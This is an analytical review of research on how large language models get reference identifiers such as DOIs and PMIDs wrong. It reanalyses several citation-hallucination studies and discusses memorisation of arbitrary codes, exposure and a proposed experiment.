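When only part of a DOI is predictable, a model can write that part and guess the rest. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* contains a likely example. Asked to list works that cite a paper on nerve damage in long COVID, GPT-4.1 mini gave one of them the DOI 10.1016/j.jns.2024.120123. The prefix belongs to the publisher Elsevier, "jns" is the code for the *Journal of the Neurological Sciences*, and real DOIs from that journal have the same form. The model listed five works for this paper, and none of their DOIs passed the study's validity check.

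A guessed identifier is more likely to lead to a real paper when more of the possible numbers are in use. A guessed DOI for *Scientific Reports* usually leads to no paper, because the model has to match both a five-digit number that the publisher used that year and the final character that goes with it. arXiv numbers its preprints consecutively within each month, so a guess in the right range leads to a real preprint, usually on another subject.

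PMIDs are like arXiv numbers in this respect. PubMed assigns them in sequence to new records, as the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)* explains. A high number usually means that PubMed added the record recently, so a model may be able to infer the first digit or two from the year, but not the rest. Almost every number up to the latest belongs to some article, so a wrong PMID usually leads to a different article.

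PubMed records used to carry a second number of eight digits, the MEDLINE Unique Identifier. Knecht (2001), in *Future of the MEDLINE Unique Identifier*, advised readers to use the PMID in bibliographies instead. Some older bibliographies may therefore contain eight-digit numbers that look like PMIDs but aren't, which may add some confusion.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test that Alkaissi and McFarlane published in 2023. ChatGPT gave them five references on a medical topic. All five titles were invented, and the PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. When they asked again, ChatGPT repeated the titles but changed the years and the PMIDs. A model can't work out a PMID's digits from the topic, as it can a plausible title, so an identifier that changes between attempts is probably a guess.

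### Missing, dead, misdirected or right

A model can leave the DOI out, give one that resolves to nothing, give one that resolves to another work, or give the right one. Most studies combine at least two of these outcomes, but three of them provide enough detail to separate all four:

| References | Total | No DOI | Resolves to nothing | Resolves to another work | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
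| GPT-4.1 mini, real publications | 50 | 38 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, fabricated references | 35 | 2 | 12 | 21 | Impossible |
| GPT-3.5, natural sciences | 55 | 3 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5, humanities | 47 | 1 | 28 | 14 | 4 |

The results for GPT-4.1 mini come from *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Although the prompt identified each publication, the model left out most of the DOIs. Some publishers build the DOI from the volume and page number, so the study's claim that nobody can guess or infer a DOI is too strong. The sample is also too small to show that the model never produces a correct DOI. A model that gets one in five right would still get 12 wrong in a row about 7% of the time.

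In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on three mental disorders. It attached DOIs to 33 of its 35 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Random digits would probably lead to real articles less often. GPT-4o may have generated numbers within ranges where most are in use, or reproduced other papers' DOIs from its training data. The study doesn't report how close the wrong DOIs were to real ones from the journals named, which would help decide between these explanations.

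Of the 141 references to real works, 135 had a DOI that the researchers could score, and 51 of those DOIs (37.8%) were wrong. That was the highest error rate of any field, ahead of the volume and pages at about 30% each. Across the general and specialized reviews combined, the DOI error rate was 27% for major depressive disorder, 34% for binge eating disorder and 65% for body dysmorphic disorder. The researchers chose these disorders because they differ in how much research exists, and the least studied, body dysmorphic disorder, had the highest error rate. The exact figures for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder are uncertain because they come from only 41 and 31 references.

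*Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (Bridges, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found many DOI errors in the references that ChatGPT-4 gave to support its diagnoses. Of 201 DOIs, 76 were correct, 83 incorrect and 42 "non-existent". The study does not define these terms, so the 42 could be DOIs that lead to nothing, DOIs that ChatGPT left out, or a mixture. Only 70 of the references were correct, so at least six had the right DOI but an error elsewhere.

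The instructions in a prompt can lead a model to omit a DOI instead of giving a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues gave four models five sets of instructions. With one set, the models often left out the DOI or wrote "n/a", while with the others they sometimes gave plausible but invalid DOIs. A low rate of wrong DOIs may therefore mean only that the model gave fewer DOIs.

A DOI that fails to resolve isn't always the model's fault. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, an audit of AI survey papers that had labeled 154 references with apparently broken links as hallucinations. In 116 of these, the PDF had lost the space after the DOI, so the program included the text that followed. Another 33 DOIs were cut short, for instance to "10.48550/ar". The remaining five had the form of complete arXiv DOIs. At least 149 of the 154 failures therefore can't be used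 to judge whether the printed DOI was wrong.

### GPT-3.5 in the sciences and humanities

The two GPT-3.5 rows in the table come from Mugaanyi and colleagues, who tested the model in July and August 2023. They asked it to write introductions on ten topics, with a DOI for each reference. The "natural sciences" topics were clinical or biomedical, and the "humanities" topics concerned philosophy or psychology. The DOI was right in 32.7% of natural science references and 8.5% of humanities references.

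The researchers don't report the four outcomes directly, but their counts are enough to calculate them. In the natural sciences, 39 DOIs existed and 18 of those were right, so the other 21 belonged to other works. The researchers classed 34 DOIs as hallucinated, meaning that they either didn't exist or belonged to another work. Subtracting the 21 leaves 13 that didn't exist. Three references fit none of these groups, most likely because they had no DOI. The same subtraction gives the figures for the humanities.

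About three quarters of the references in each group were real, 40 in the natural sciences and 36 in the humanities. Among these, the DOI was right for 45% in the natural sciences and 11% in the humanities, so fabricated references can't explain the gap between the disciplines.

Mugaanyi and colleagues suggest that humanities publishers were slower to adopt DOIs, and that humanities writers cite more books and other works without them. If so, part of the gap arises because the prompt asked for a DOI with every reference, and any DOI the model gave for a work without one was wrong. The study doesn't report how many of the cited works had DOIs, so the 8.5% may understate how often GPT-3.5 gave the right DOI when one existed.

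The study also measured the Levenshtein distance between the generated DOIs and the correct ones, meaning the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In the abstract, the distance is higher for the humanities, but in the table and the results text it is higher for the natural sciences (64.13, against 42.15 for the humanities).

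The numbers are too high to be edit distances. Turning one string into another never takes more edits than the longer string has characters, and most DOIs have fewer than 40. The researchers used a Python package called thefuzz, whose standard functions give a similarity score from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match. If 64.13 and 42.15 are similarity scores with the wrong label, the natural science DOIs were closer to the correct ones, which agrees with the accuracy figures and the abstract's conclusion.

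### Ten countries

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3 on research about how people look for and use information. Each prompt named one of ten countries and asked for 20 journal articles with DOIs. The models returned 3,451 references, and a program looked up the DOIs in Crossref's database. The study counts a DOI as hallucinated if this lookup fails:

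DOI hallucination rate = DOIs that fail the lookup ÷ all DOIs given

Failure rates were above 80% for the lower-middle-income countries (India, Kenya and Bangladesh), compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. Almost every DOI from Gemini failed for Bangladesh. The study gives no overall rate, but its statistical tests cover 3,248 DOIs, of which 1,172 appear to have been valid. That would put the overall failure rate at about 64%.

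Kim and colleagues think that models probably saw less research from poorer countries in training. This is plausible, but there may also be fewer articles about those countries to cite. A model asked to list 20 articles on information use in Bangladesh may run out of real ones sooner than it would for the United States, however accurately it reproduces DOIs. The researchers considered the literature on all ten countries large enough for the test, but they did not check whether the titles, authors or journals were real. Their rates therefore combine wrong DOIs for real articles with DOIs for invented ones.

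Failure was slightly more strongly associated with the choice of model than with the country's income level. For the high-income and upper-middle-income countries, failure rates also rose from about 45–55% for older publications to 65–75% for those dated in the 2020s. Complete references were no less likely to fail, since the references for India and Bangladesh almost always had all five requested fields.

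A DOI that leads to the wrong article passes this test, so the true error rate is probably higher, as the researchers acknowledge. The test would also count some correct DOIs as hallucinated, because Crossref's database does not hold records for DOIs registered with other agencies, such as mEDRA. This probably affects few references, but it may affect some countries more than others because the agencies' members are in different places.

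### When either identifier is enough

The models in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues look much better at identifiers, largely because of the scoring. The prompt asked for a PMID or a DOI, and a reference counted as verifiable if either was correct, so one with a correct DOI and a wrong PMID passed.

Besides the 7,581 verifiable references, 2,948 had a real title but no working identifier. So the share of references with a real title that had at least one working identifier was:

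7,581 ÷ (7,581 + 2,948) ≈ 72%

When the researchers accepted only PMIDs, the verifiable share of all responses fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. That 18.0% is about 42% of the references with real titles. Another 30% of the references with real titles were verifiable only by their DOIs.

This doesn't mean that models get DOIs right more often than PMIDs. Some may have given only a DOI, as the prompt allowed, and a missing PMID fails the stricter test just as a wrong one does. The 42% is therefore a lower limit on how often the PMID was right when a model gave one. The 30% doesn't measure DOI accuracy either, because many references with a correct PMID may also have had a correct DOI.

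The 72% also excludes every reference with an invented title and pools 26 models, some of which hardly ever produced a working identifier. It therefore can't be compared with the DOI accuracy of 16 to 20% in the test by Chelli and colleagues, which required the DOI itself to be right.

As with titles, models rarely copied identifiers from fabricated references already in print. The overlap with identifiers in the removed references was 0.1%.

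### When the DOI scores higher than the title

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles when listing 15 references at a time. DOIs also scored higher than titles in lists of 5 references (54.9% against 45.8%) and 10 references (53.8% against 43.4%). This is surprising because a title is easier to infer than a DOI and appears wherever people discuss the paper. The scores imply that at least 13.3% of the references in the lists of 15 had a "correct" DOI and a wrong title.

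The researchers suggest that this model has memorized an unusually large number of exact identifiers. Memory alone is a weak explanation. The 14B model from the same family got only 20.0% of DOIs right, while its title score of 29.1% was much closer to the larger model's. A larger model should remember more, but it is unclear why the improvement should be so much greater for DOIs than for titles.

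The scoring method offers a simpler explanation. The program looked up each reference by its DOI if it had one, so a DOI belonging to another paper would make the title and authors look wrong, as in the test by Hell and colleagues. The DOI would still match, because the program had used it to find the record.

Chen and colleagues don't say how they judged whether a DOI was correct, so they may have counted DOIs that belong to other works as correct. Their second check, by a model with web search, might have caught some of these cases, but they don't say whether it also changed the labels of individual fields.

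Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct may have given arXiv DOIs more often than the other models, which could explain why it stands out. All the topics were in computer science, where many papers are on arXiv, and a guessed arXiv number often belongs to a real preprint. If so, many of the model's wrong guesses would have retrieved a record and might have counted as correct. Breaking down the DOIs by prefix would be an easy way to test this, but the study does not do so.

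DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B also scored higher on DOIs than on titles, at 25.5% against 22.5%, but only when it listed 15 references. The other seven models scored higher on titles at every list length.

A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reversed the order. The model generated about 100 references, five per prompt across ten topics and two citation styles, and got 76.3% of titles and 54.6% of DOIs right. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from their main results to the choice of topics. But the title score was about 30 points higher than in the main five-reference test, while the scores for the other four fields changed by less than six points. Easier topics should have improved those fields more, so the way the researchers scored titles may also have affected the result.

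The 53.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model gave the DOI of the work it named. The model got every field right in 8.0% of its references. If a DOI counts as correct only when the title is also correct, DOI accuracy is between 8.0% and 40.2%.

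## Whether arbitrary identifiers are harder to memorize

The digits of a DOI or PMID usually have nothing to do with the paper they label, so these fields look like the hardest for a model to learn. "Harder to memorize" can mean several things. A model may be unable to guess a code it has not stored. A code may need to appear more times in the training text than a name or title before the model stores it. Or the code may appear there less often, because many reference lists leave it out.

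Arbitrary codes are hard to guess and probably appear less often in training text than titles do. There is much less evidence that models need more exposures to memorize them than to memorize equally unpredictable meaningful strings, and some experiments suggest that they don't.

### How hard each field is to guess

Surprisal measures how unpredictable a string is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(string | context)

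Surprisal is measured in bits. A string with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each additional bit halves the probability. If the number in a DOI could be any of 40,000 equally likely values, its surprisal is log₂ 40,000, or about 15 bits.

The table gives rough values for a model that has learned how journals number their articles but has no information about the particular paper. The calculation treats all candidates as equally likely, and the 40,000 and the 1,000 are round guesses.

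| Field | Candidates | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume of *Scientific Reports*, once the year is known | 1 | 0 bits |
| Year, if the topic leaves two | 2 | 1 bit |
| Year, if the topic leaves thirty | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| One coauthor | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Number in a *Scientific Reports* DOI | 40,000 | 15.3 bits |
| Five coauthors | 1,000 each | 49.8 bits |

By this estimate, the names of five coauthors have more than three times the surprisal of the DOI. Real coauthors are easier to predict than the table assumes, because people publish repeatedly with the same colleagues. But the five names would have a lower surprisal than the DOI only if the model could narrow each one down to about eight candidates. This may partly explain why Topaz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found author lists to be the worst field.

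But surprisal can't explain the whole ranking. A ten-word title with 5 bits per word also contains 50 bits, yet models get titles right far more often than author lists. Lenient matching raises the scores for titles. Models are also exposed to full titles more often, because almost every reference to a paper gives its full title, while many shorten the author list.

### Whether models have room for DOIs

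Models might get DOIs wrong because they don't have enough capacity to store them all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote short biographies containing these facts. They then trained small models on the biographies alone and used the probabilities the models gave to the correct facts to calculate how many bits each model must have stored.

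After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a number in the model's weights), and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

The birth dates in this test are a good comparison for DOIs. Each date is chosen from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years, so it has a surprisal of 16 bits, slightly more than the DOI number in the table. Models with enough parameters learned the biographies almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

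Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographical facts with ID codes made of random strings. Capacity was again about 2 bits per parameter, whatever length and variety of codes they tried. A random code therefore took up no more capacity per bit of information than a university or an employer. This makes sense because, although a university's name has meaning, nothing about an invented person indicates which university they attended, so the model has to store that link just as it has to store a code.

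We can use these figures to estimate how large a model would have to be to store 150 million DOIs, which is about the scale of Crossref's whole database. Allowing 17 bits for each DOI, enough for any five-digit number:

150,000,000 × 17 bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter ≈ 1.3 billion parameters

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, has about 25 times as many parameters, so capacity alone does not explain why models get DOIs wrong.

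But the estimate assumes that the model sees each DOI 1,000 times and sees nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li tested what happens when seven eighths of the training text is "junk" that competes for space:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 150 million DOIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 1.3 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 2.6 billion |
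| 1,000 exposures, with junk | 0.77 | 3.3 billion |
| 100 exposures, with junk, useful text marked by a special token | 0.5 | 5.1 billion |
| 100 exposures, with junk | 0.05 | 51 billion |

How much a model can memorize depends heavily on how often each fact appears in its training data. If DOIs appear rarely among a lot of other text, memorizing them alone would take more parameters than the Qwen model has. Most DOIs probably appear far fewer than 100 times in a training set, so the true requirement could be even higher.

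The estimate also leaves out everything else a model has to store, including the titles and authors that go with the DOIs. A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when a fact always appears in the same wording, a model can memorize the text and still be almost completely unable to answer questions about it. DOIs nearly always appear in the same setting, at the end of a reference.

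The same experiments offer some evidence on whether splitting numbers into digits makes them harder to store. One tokenizer could treat a year such as 1991 as a single token, while another split it into four digits. Switching between them noticeably affected only the smallest models. The experiments tested birth years in biographies, not page numbers or DOIs, but they give no evidence that digit splitting seriously hinders large models.

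### Codes and meaningful facts with equal exposure

In real training text, a paper's title and its DOI appear different numbers of times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this imbalance by inserting invented biographies into ordinary web text and training models on the result. Each biography had nine attributes, including a nationality, a university, a birthday, an occupation and a UUID, a random code of 32 characters. The researchers chose at random how often each biography appeared, from 0 to 256 times, so all of a person's attributes appeared equally often.

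Models that had seen a biography many times could complete it with the right UUID, even though a UUID contains about 120 random bits, eight times as many as the DOI number in the table. In one test, they did worse on an ordinary attribute, occupation. The researchers gave them only a person's name and nationality and offered several candidates for another attribute. The models picked the right occupation less than half the time, even for the most repeated biographies, but were almost always right about the other attributes.

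However, the models needed the surrounding text to produce the UUID. They wrote it correctly when given everything that came before it in the biography, but continued with a generic statement when given only the person's name. They could still pick the UUID out of a list of candidates, so they had stored something about it that the short prompt did not bring out.

The same may be true of DOIs. A model writing a full reference produces the DOI after the authors, title and journal, much as in the training text, while a model asked for the DOI from the title alone has less context. The same model could therefore be better at one task than the other, but none of the tests of references compares them.

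This experiment is the best available evidence that arbitrary codes do not need many more exposures, but it does not settle the question. The UUID always came last, so it had the most text before it. The researchers also did not match the attributes for surprisal. Nationality, for example, can be partly guessed from a name.

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on how much other text it is trained on. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on 500 billion tokens remembered the inserted text less well than one trained on 100 billion, although the text appeared equally often in both training sets. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 appearances in 100 billion tokens would equal 2,400 in 15 trillion, the amount of training text Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3. That figure is probably higher than a large commercial model needs, because larger models memorize from fewer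 exposures. Timing matters too, since models forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

### Ontology codes and gene symbols

Biology and medicine have standard vocabularies, called ontologies, that give each concept a code. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, which covers signs of disease, the code for "tremor" is HP:0001337. In the Gene Ontology, "nucleus" is GO:0005634. Unlike these codes, gene symbols resemble the names they stand for, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53". In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) used this difference to study how models learn identifiers.

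They first asked GPT-4o for the identifier for each name. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 pairs from each vocabulary. They wrote five versions of each question and trained on the full set 20 times, so the model saw each pair 100 times.

| Identifier | GPT-4o, correct | Small model, newly correct on trained pairs | Small model, newly correct on unseen pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
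| Human Phenotype Ontology code | 8.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Gene Ontology code | 35.6% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
| Gene symbol | 95.3% | 24.0% | 7.0% |

Training on 200 Gene Ontology codes taught the model almost nothing about other codes, because the codes are arbitrary and no rule connects them. Training on gene symbols helped with some symbols outside the training set, but the net gain was small because the model also got wrong 4.6% of the unseen pairs it had previously got right.

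For trained pairs, the gain on gene symbols looks low only because the model already got most of them right. It had been getting 29% wrong, and training raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points, which is 83% of the possible gain. For Gene Ontology codes, the same calculation gives 79%. Among the items it had been getting wrong, the model therefore learned arbitrary codes about as well as meaningful symbols after 100 exposures. The comparison is slightly biased against gene symbols, because the ones the model had been getting wrong were probably the hardest to guess.

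Both kinds of arbitrary code consist of two letters and seven digits, but GPT-4o was four times as accurate on one as on the other, and the smaller model could learn only one of them. Arbitrariness can't explain that difference, which Pericharla and colleagues attribute to how often the models had seen the codes before fine-tuning. The sampled Human Phenotype Ontology codes appeared an average of 1.1 times in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, and the Gene Ontology codes about 17 times.

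Gene symbols were far more common than either. The study describes them as about 200 times as common as Human Phenotype Ontology codes, but its reported averages, roughly 1,860 and 1.1, give a ratio of about 1,700. GPT-4o's 95.3% therefore reflects both the meaning of the symbols and their frequency, and the study can't separate the two effects.

The names of the signs in the Human Phenotype Ontology, such as "tremor", appeared more than 23,000 times on average. A concept can thus be very common in a model's training data while its code hardly ever appears there, and the same may be true of a famous paper and its DOI. If so, counting how often people mention a paper would overstate how often its DOI appears in the training data.

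Still, 100 exposures during fine-tuning taught the model surprisingly few of these codes. The difference between one and 17 earlier appearances seems small by comparison, so something else about the two sets may have mattered too. Pericharla and colleagues cite another study in which up to 100 passes through the training data improved recall of rare codes, so learning them is possible.

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, tested recall on a larger scale, without fine-tuning. GPT-4 gave the right code for 37.5% of 11,494 diseases in ICD-10, an international classification, and for 12.7% of 42,854 Gene Ontology concepts. The figure was 1.3% for Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, and 0.7% for a sample of 30,000 entries from Wikidata, a general database. A Gene Ontology code is one of 42,854, so its surprisal is 15.4 bits, almost the same as that of the DOI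 number in the table.

ICD-10 codes are easier because the ones in the test had at most four characters and because related diseases have neighboring codes, so a model can infer part of a code from the type of disease.

The researchers also searched the web for pages containing both a concept's name and its code. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by number of pages and compared each group's rank with the models' accuracy on it. For the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation was 0.993 for GPT-3.5 and 0.982 for GPT-4, where 1 means that accuracy rises with every step up in page count.

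This is strong evidence that exposure matters, but a correlation between group averages is a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular code. If accuracy rose steadily from 1% in the rarest group to 50% in the most common, the rank correlation would be 1, even though the model would still get half the codes in the most common group wrong. Common concepts may also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having shorter names.

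When GPT-4 got a Gene Ontology code wrong, it usually gave a real code for another concept, and only 7.6% of its wrong answers were codes that did not exist. The wrong concept's name often shared words with the right one. So GPT-4 had learned which codes exist and, to some extent, which subjects they belong to, but not exactly which concept each one labels. A similar error could produce a DOI that resolves to another paper in the same field.

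### Why unpredictable strings can be easier to memorize

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, found that models memorize unpredictable strings sooner than predictable ones. They trained models repeatedly on strings of up to 1,024 random letters, drawn from alphabets of two to 26 letters. A larger alphabet makes each letter harder to guess and gives the string higher entropy, which is its average surprisal per letter.

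Learning had two phases. The models first learned which letters the string contained and guessed among them, which worked better for small alphabets. They then began to memorize the sequence, and became more accurate on strings with larger alphabets than on the others. After 100 repetitions, two of the models had still not fully memorized the two-letter and four-letter strings. The same thing happened when every string used 26 letters but some were easier to predict because they contained many copies of "a", so alphabet size was not the cause.

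The likely explanation is that models use the last few letters to recall the next one. In a random string of 1,024 letters from a two-letter alphabet, each run of three letters appears about 128 times, and each of the two letters follows it about half the time. A 26-letter alphabet has 17,576 possible runs of three, so most runs in a string of the same length appear only once and have only one next letter. Short runs therefore identify a place much better in the 26-letter string, even though its letters are less predictable.

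Speicher and colleagues offer this only as a starting point. When they built strings in which short runs of letters better predicted the next letter but the overall mix of letters stayed the same, the models did not memorize those strings faster.

If the explanation is right, DOIs would be hard to memorize more because of their uninformative prefixes than because their digits are random. In a *Scientific Reports* DOI, the characters just before the number depend only on the journal and year, so the model has to rely on the title and authors further back to identify the paper. A later coauthor's name, by contrast, comes right after another author's name, which is often distinctive.

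Practice may also make arbitrary strings easier to memorize. One model needed 29 repetitions to learn its first 26-letter string almost perfectly, but only eight to learn a new one after it had memorized 15 others. However, it forgot the earlier strings as it learned new ones. A model that reads millions of DOIs might get better at storing them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In contrast, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a 2025 finding by Huang and colleagues that models memorize simpler, lower-entropy data more easily. The results may differ because researchers define memorization differently. If they count any text that a model reproduces, predictable text will seem easier to memorize, because the model could have produced some of it without having seen it.

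Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that removes this advantage. It counts as memorization only the improvement in how well a model predicts a string after training on it, compared with the best a model can do after training on everything else.

They tested three strings from an artificial language. Under the usual measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after six passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. Their measure reversed the order, because the model could learn the most frequent string's patterns from other strings.

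The same correction would change how we compare fields. A model may have worked out the right year from the paper's topic, but if it gives the right DOI number, it has almost certainly memorized it. Raw accuracy therefore makes years look better memorized than they are.

### Citation counts as a measure of exposure

Researchers usually can't count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training data, so some use citation counts instead. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 records by hand. The records described real papers in 81 cases, some with errors.

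For those 81, Niimi used a language model to turn each generated record and the true one into lists of numbers, then measured their similarity. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). It was close to the maximum above about 1,000 citations, and he concludes that GPT-4.1 has memorized such records almost word for word.

That conclusion is too strong for individual fields. The similarity score reflects the general meaning of the whole record, so one wrong digit in a page number would barely change it. A paper with 1,000 citations could therefore have a near-perfect score and the wrong pages. The requested fields included volume, issue and pages, but not the DOI.

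The sample was also small, and the model chose the papers itself. But the result agrees with the larger test by Zhong and colleagues, in which models recalled authors much better for highly cited papers.

Niimi also noticed that in partly wrong records, the title, year and first author tended to be right while the other details were merely plausible. Some fields therefore seem to need more citations than others before a model gets them right. Exposure alone could explain this, because many mentions of a paper leave out the volume and pages.

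### Facts that appear only once

A mathematical argument suggests that language models can't avoid inventing some facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that a model's rate of false statements depends on how many arbitrary facts, ones it can't work out from other facts, appear exactly once in its training data.

The argument starts by estimating how much a sample has missed. If 30% of the facts in a sample appear in it only once, the next fact drawn from the same source has roughly a 30% chance of being new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur in real text, must therefore give about 30% probability to facts it has not seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and most of the plausible ones are false, so it will make false statements almost 30% of the time.

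For a training set of n documents with at most one fact each, the simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term on the right determines which fields of a reference the result can cover. If a DOI number has 40,000 candidates, 39,999 of them are false, and the term is only about 0.0075. If a year has two candidates, one is false, and the term is 300. That puts the right-hand side far below zero, so the inequality gives no information about years. It is useful only for fields that are very hard to guess, such as DOIs and long author lists.

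Kalai and Vempala do not think their argument explains invented references. They write that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", because most titles appear more than once. Even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause.

They discuss titles, not DOIs, and their reasoning applies less well to DOIs. A CV or a reference list may give the title without the DOI, so a title that appears 20 times in the training data could have its DOI beside it only once, or never. If that is common, their argument implies that a model will get DOIs wrong even for papers whose titles it has memorized well. Deciding this would require the share of title and DOI pairs that appear exactly once in a large training set, which nobody seems to have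 published.

The result also has limits that matter for chatbots. It describes a model that writes without a prompt, and it applies in full only to a calibrated model. Later training can make a model less calibrated but more accurate, for instance by teaching it to leave out a DOI it has not memorized. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same mathematics, notes that without one of the original assumptions about probabilities, the error term grows with the size of the training set until the inequality gives no useful bound.

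### An experiment to separate arbitrariness from exposure

None of these studies varies arbitrariness and exposure independently while keeping surprisal the same. Researchers could do so by extending Wei and colleagues' design. They would invent several thousand papers and insert references to them into ordinary training text.

Each reference would have two extra fields, a five-digit number and a phrase of ordinary words such as "copper harbor", each chosen at random from its own list of 40,000. Both would have a surprisal of 15.3 bits, and neither could be inferred from the rest of the reference. The researchers would choose phrases with as many tokens as the numbers and would swap the order of the fields in half the references, so that neither had the advantage of coming last.

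They would then vary how often each field appears separately. In some references the number would appear 64 times and the phrase four times, in others the reverse, and in others both would appear equally often. The title would appear 64 times in every case, as it might for a real paper whose DOI many reference lists omit.

After training, the researchers would ask the model for each field once after the whole reference and once after the title alone. They would ask the same questions about papers left out of the training text, to measure how often the model guessed correctly.

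If arbitrary codes are inherently harder to memorize, the model will need more exposures to the numbers than to the phrases to reach the same accuracy. If only exposure matters, the model will be equally accurate on both when they appear equally often. A gap that appears only when the prompt contains just the title would mean that the model stores the numbers as well as the phrases but retrieves them less reliably.

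To apply the result to real references, researchers would also have to count how often real titles appear with and without their DOIs in a public training set. They could then check whether models trained on that set get DOIs wrong about as often as those counts predict. Even the smallest models in the *Hubble* study, with about a billion parameters, memorize inserted text, so the experiment would not need a model close to commercial size.

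## Whether errors come singly or together

Error rates for separate fields don't show how the errors are spread over references. If 10% of author lists and 10% of venues are wrong, the same tenth of the references could contain both errors, or a fifth could each contain one. If errors tend to come together, one wrong field is a reason to distrust the rest. In the best test of this, which used models with web search, most faulty references had only one or two wrong fields, but a wrong author, year or venue usually came with other errors.

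### One error given another

A conditional error rate is how often one field is wrong among the references where another field is wrong:

P(title wrong | author wrong) = references with both wrong ÷ references with the author wrong

Rao and Callison-Burch calculated this for every pair of fields in their 2,793 entries. The last column of the table gives the error rate in all entries, for comparison.

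| Field known to be wrong | Second field | Second field also wrong | Second field wrong in all entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Title | 71% | 19% |
| Title | Author | 33% | 9% |
| Author | Year | 74% | 12% |
| Author | Venue | 77% | 12% |
| Year | Venue | 87% | 12% |
| Year | DOI | 91% | 25% |
| Venue | DOI | 98% | 25% |

The author was wrong in about 249 entries, the title in about 542, and both in about 178. The title was therefore wrong in 71% of the entries with a wrong author, while the author was wrong in 33% of the entries with a wrong title. Rao and Callison-Burch take this difference as a sign of two distinct kinds of failure, but it shows only that titles were wrong about twice as often as authors. When either is wrong, the other is about 3.7 times as likely to be wrong too.

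Some of the clustering comes from mixing easy and hard papers, since a model with little information about a paper will tend to get several fields wrong. If venue and DOI errors were independent within each of the test's three groups (highly cited, little cited and recent papers), the DOI would be wrong in about 37% of the entries with a wrong venue. That is higher than the 25% rate across all entries but far below the observed 98%, so something besides a paper's group also links these errors.

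### Missing fields or another paper's record

According to Rao and Callison-Burch, errors in the author, year and venue occur together because the model has returned the record of a different paper. They call this wholesale entry substitution and contrast it with isolated field errors, such as a wrong page range in an otherwise correct entry.

Omissions better explain much of the clustering. The conditional rates evidently count a missing field as wrong, because they are consistent with the overall error rates that do. About 247 of the roughly 346 venue errors (about 70%) were omissions. An entry without a venue or DOI adds to the 98%, but it may well describe the right paper.

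The 23 entries without usable BibTeX count as wrong in every field, which also inflates the rates slightly. Without them, among entries with a wrong author, the title would be wrong in about 68% instead of 71%, and the venue in about 75% instead of 77%. The 98% would hardly change.

Most of the missing venues are therefore in entries that the models only partly filled in. Recent papers made up a fifth of the entries and more than half of the venue errors. A model may have found a page that gave a new paper's title and authors but not its publication details, and so left out the year, venue and DOI together. The published figures don't separate missing fields from wrong ones in each pair, so they can't confirm this.

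The researchers' own count of error types also suggests that substitution is rare. They sorted the 1,372 entries that had at least one error:

| Type | Definition | Entries | Share of faulty entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | One or two wrong fields | 895 | 65.2% |
| Mixed | Three or more wrong fields, fewer than three of them traced to another paper | 463 | 33.7% |
| Whole substitution | At least three fields traced to another paper | 14 | 1.0% |

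These counts are compatible with the high conditional rates because only 18% of the faulty entries had an author error. The most common faults, such as a missing issue number or a slightly different title, often occurred without one.

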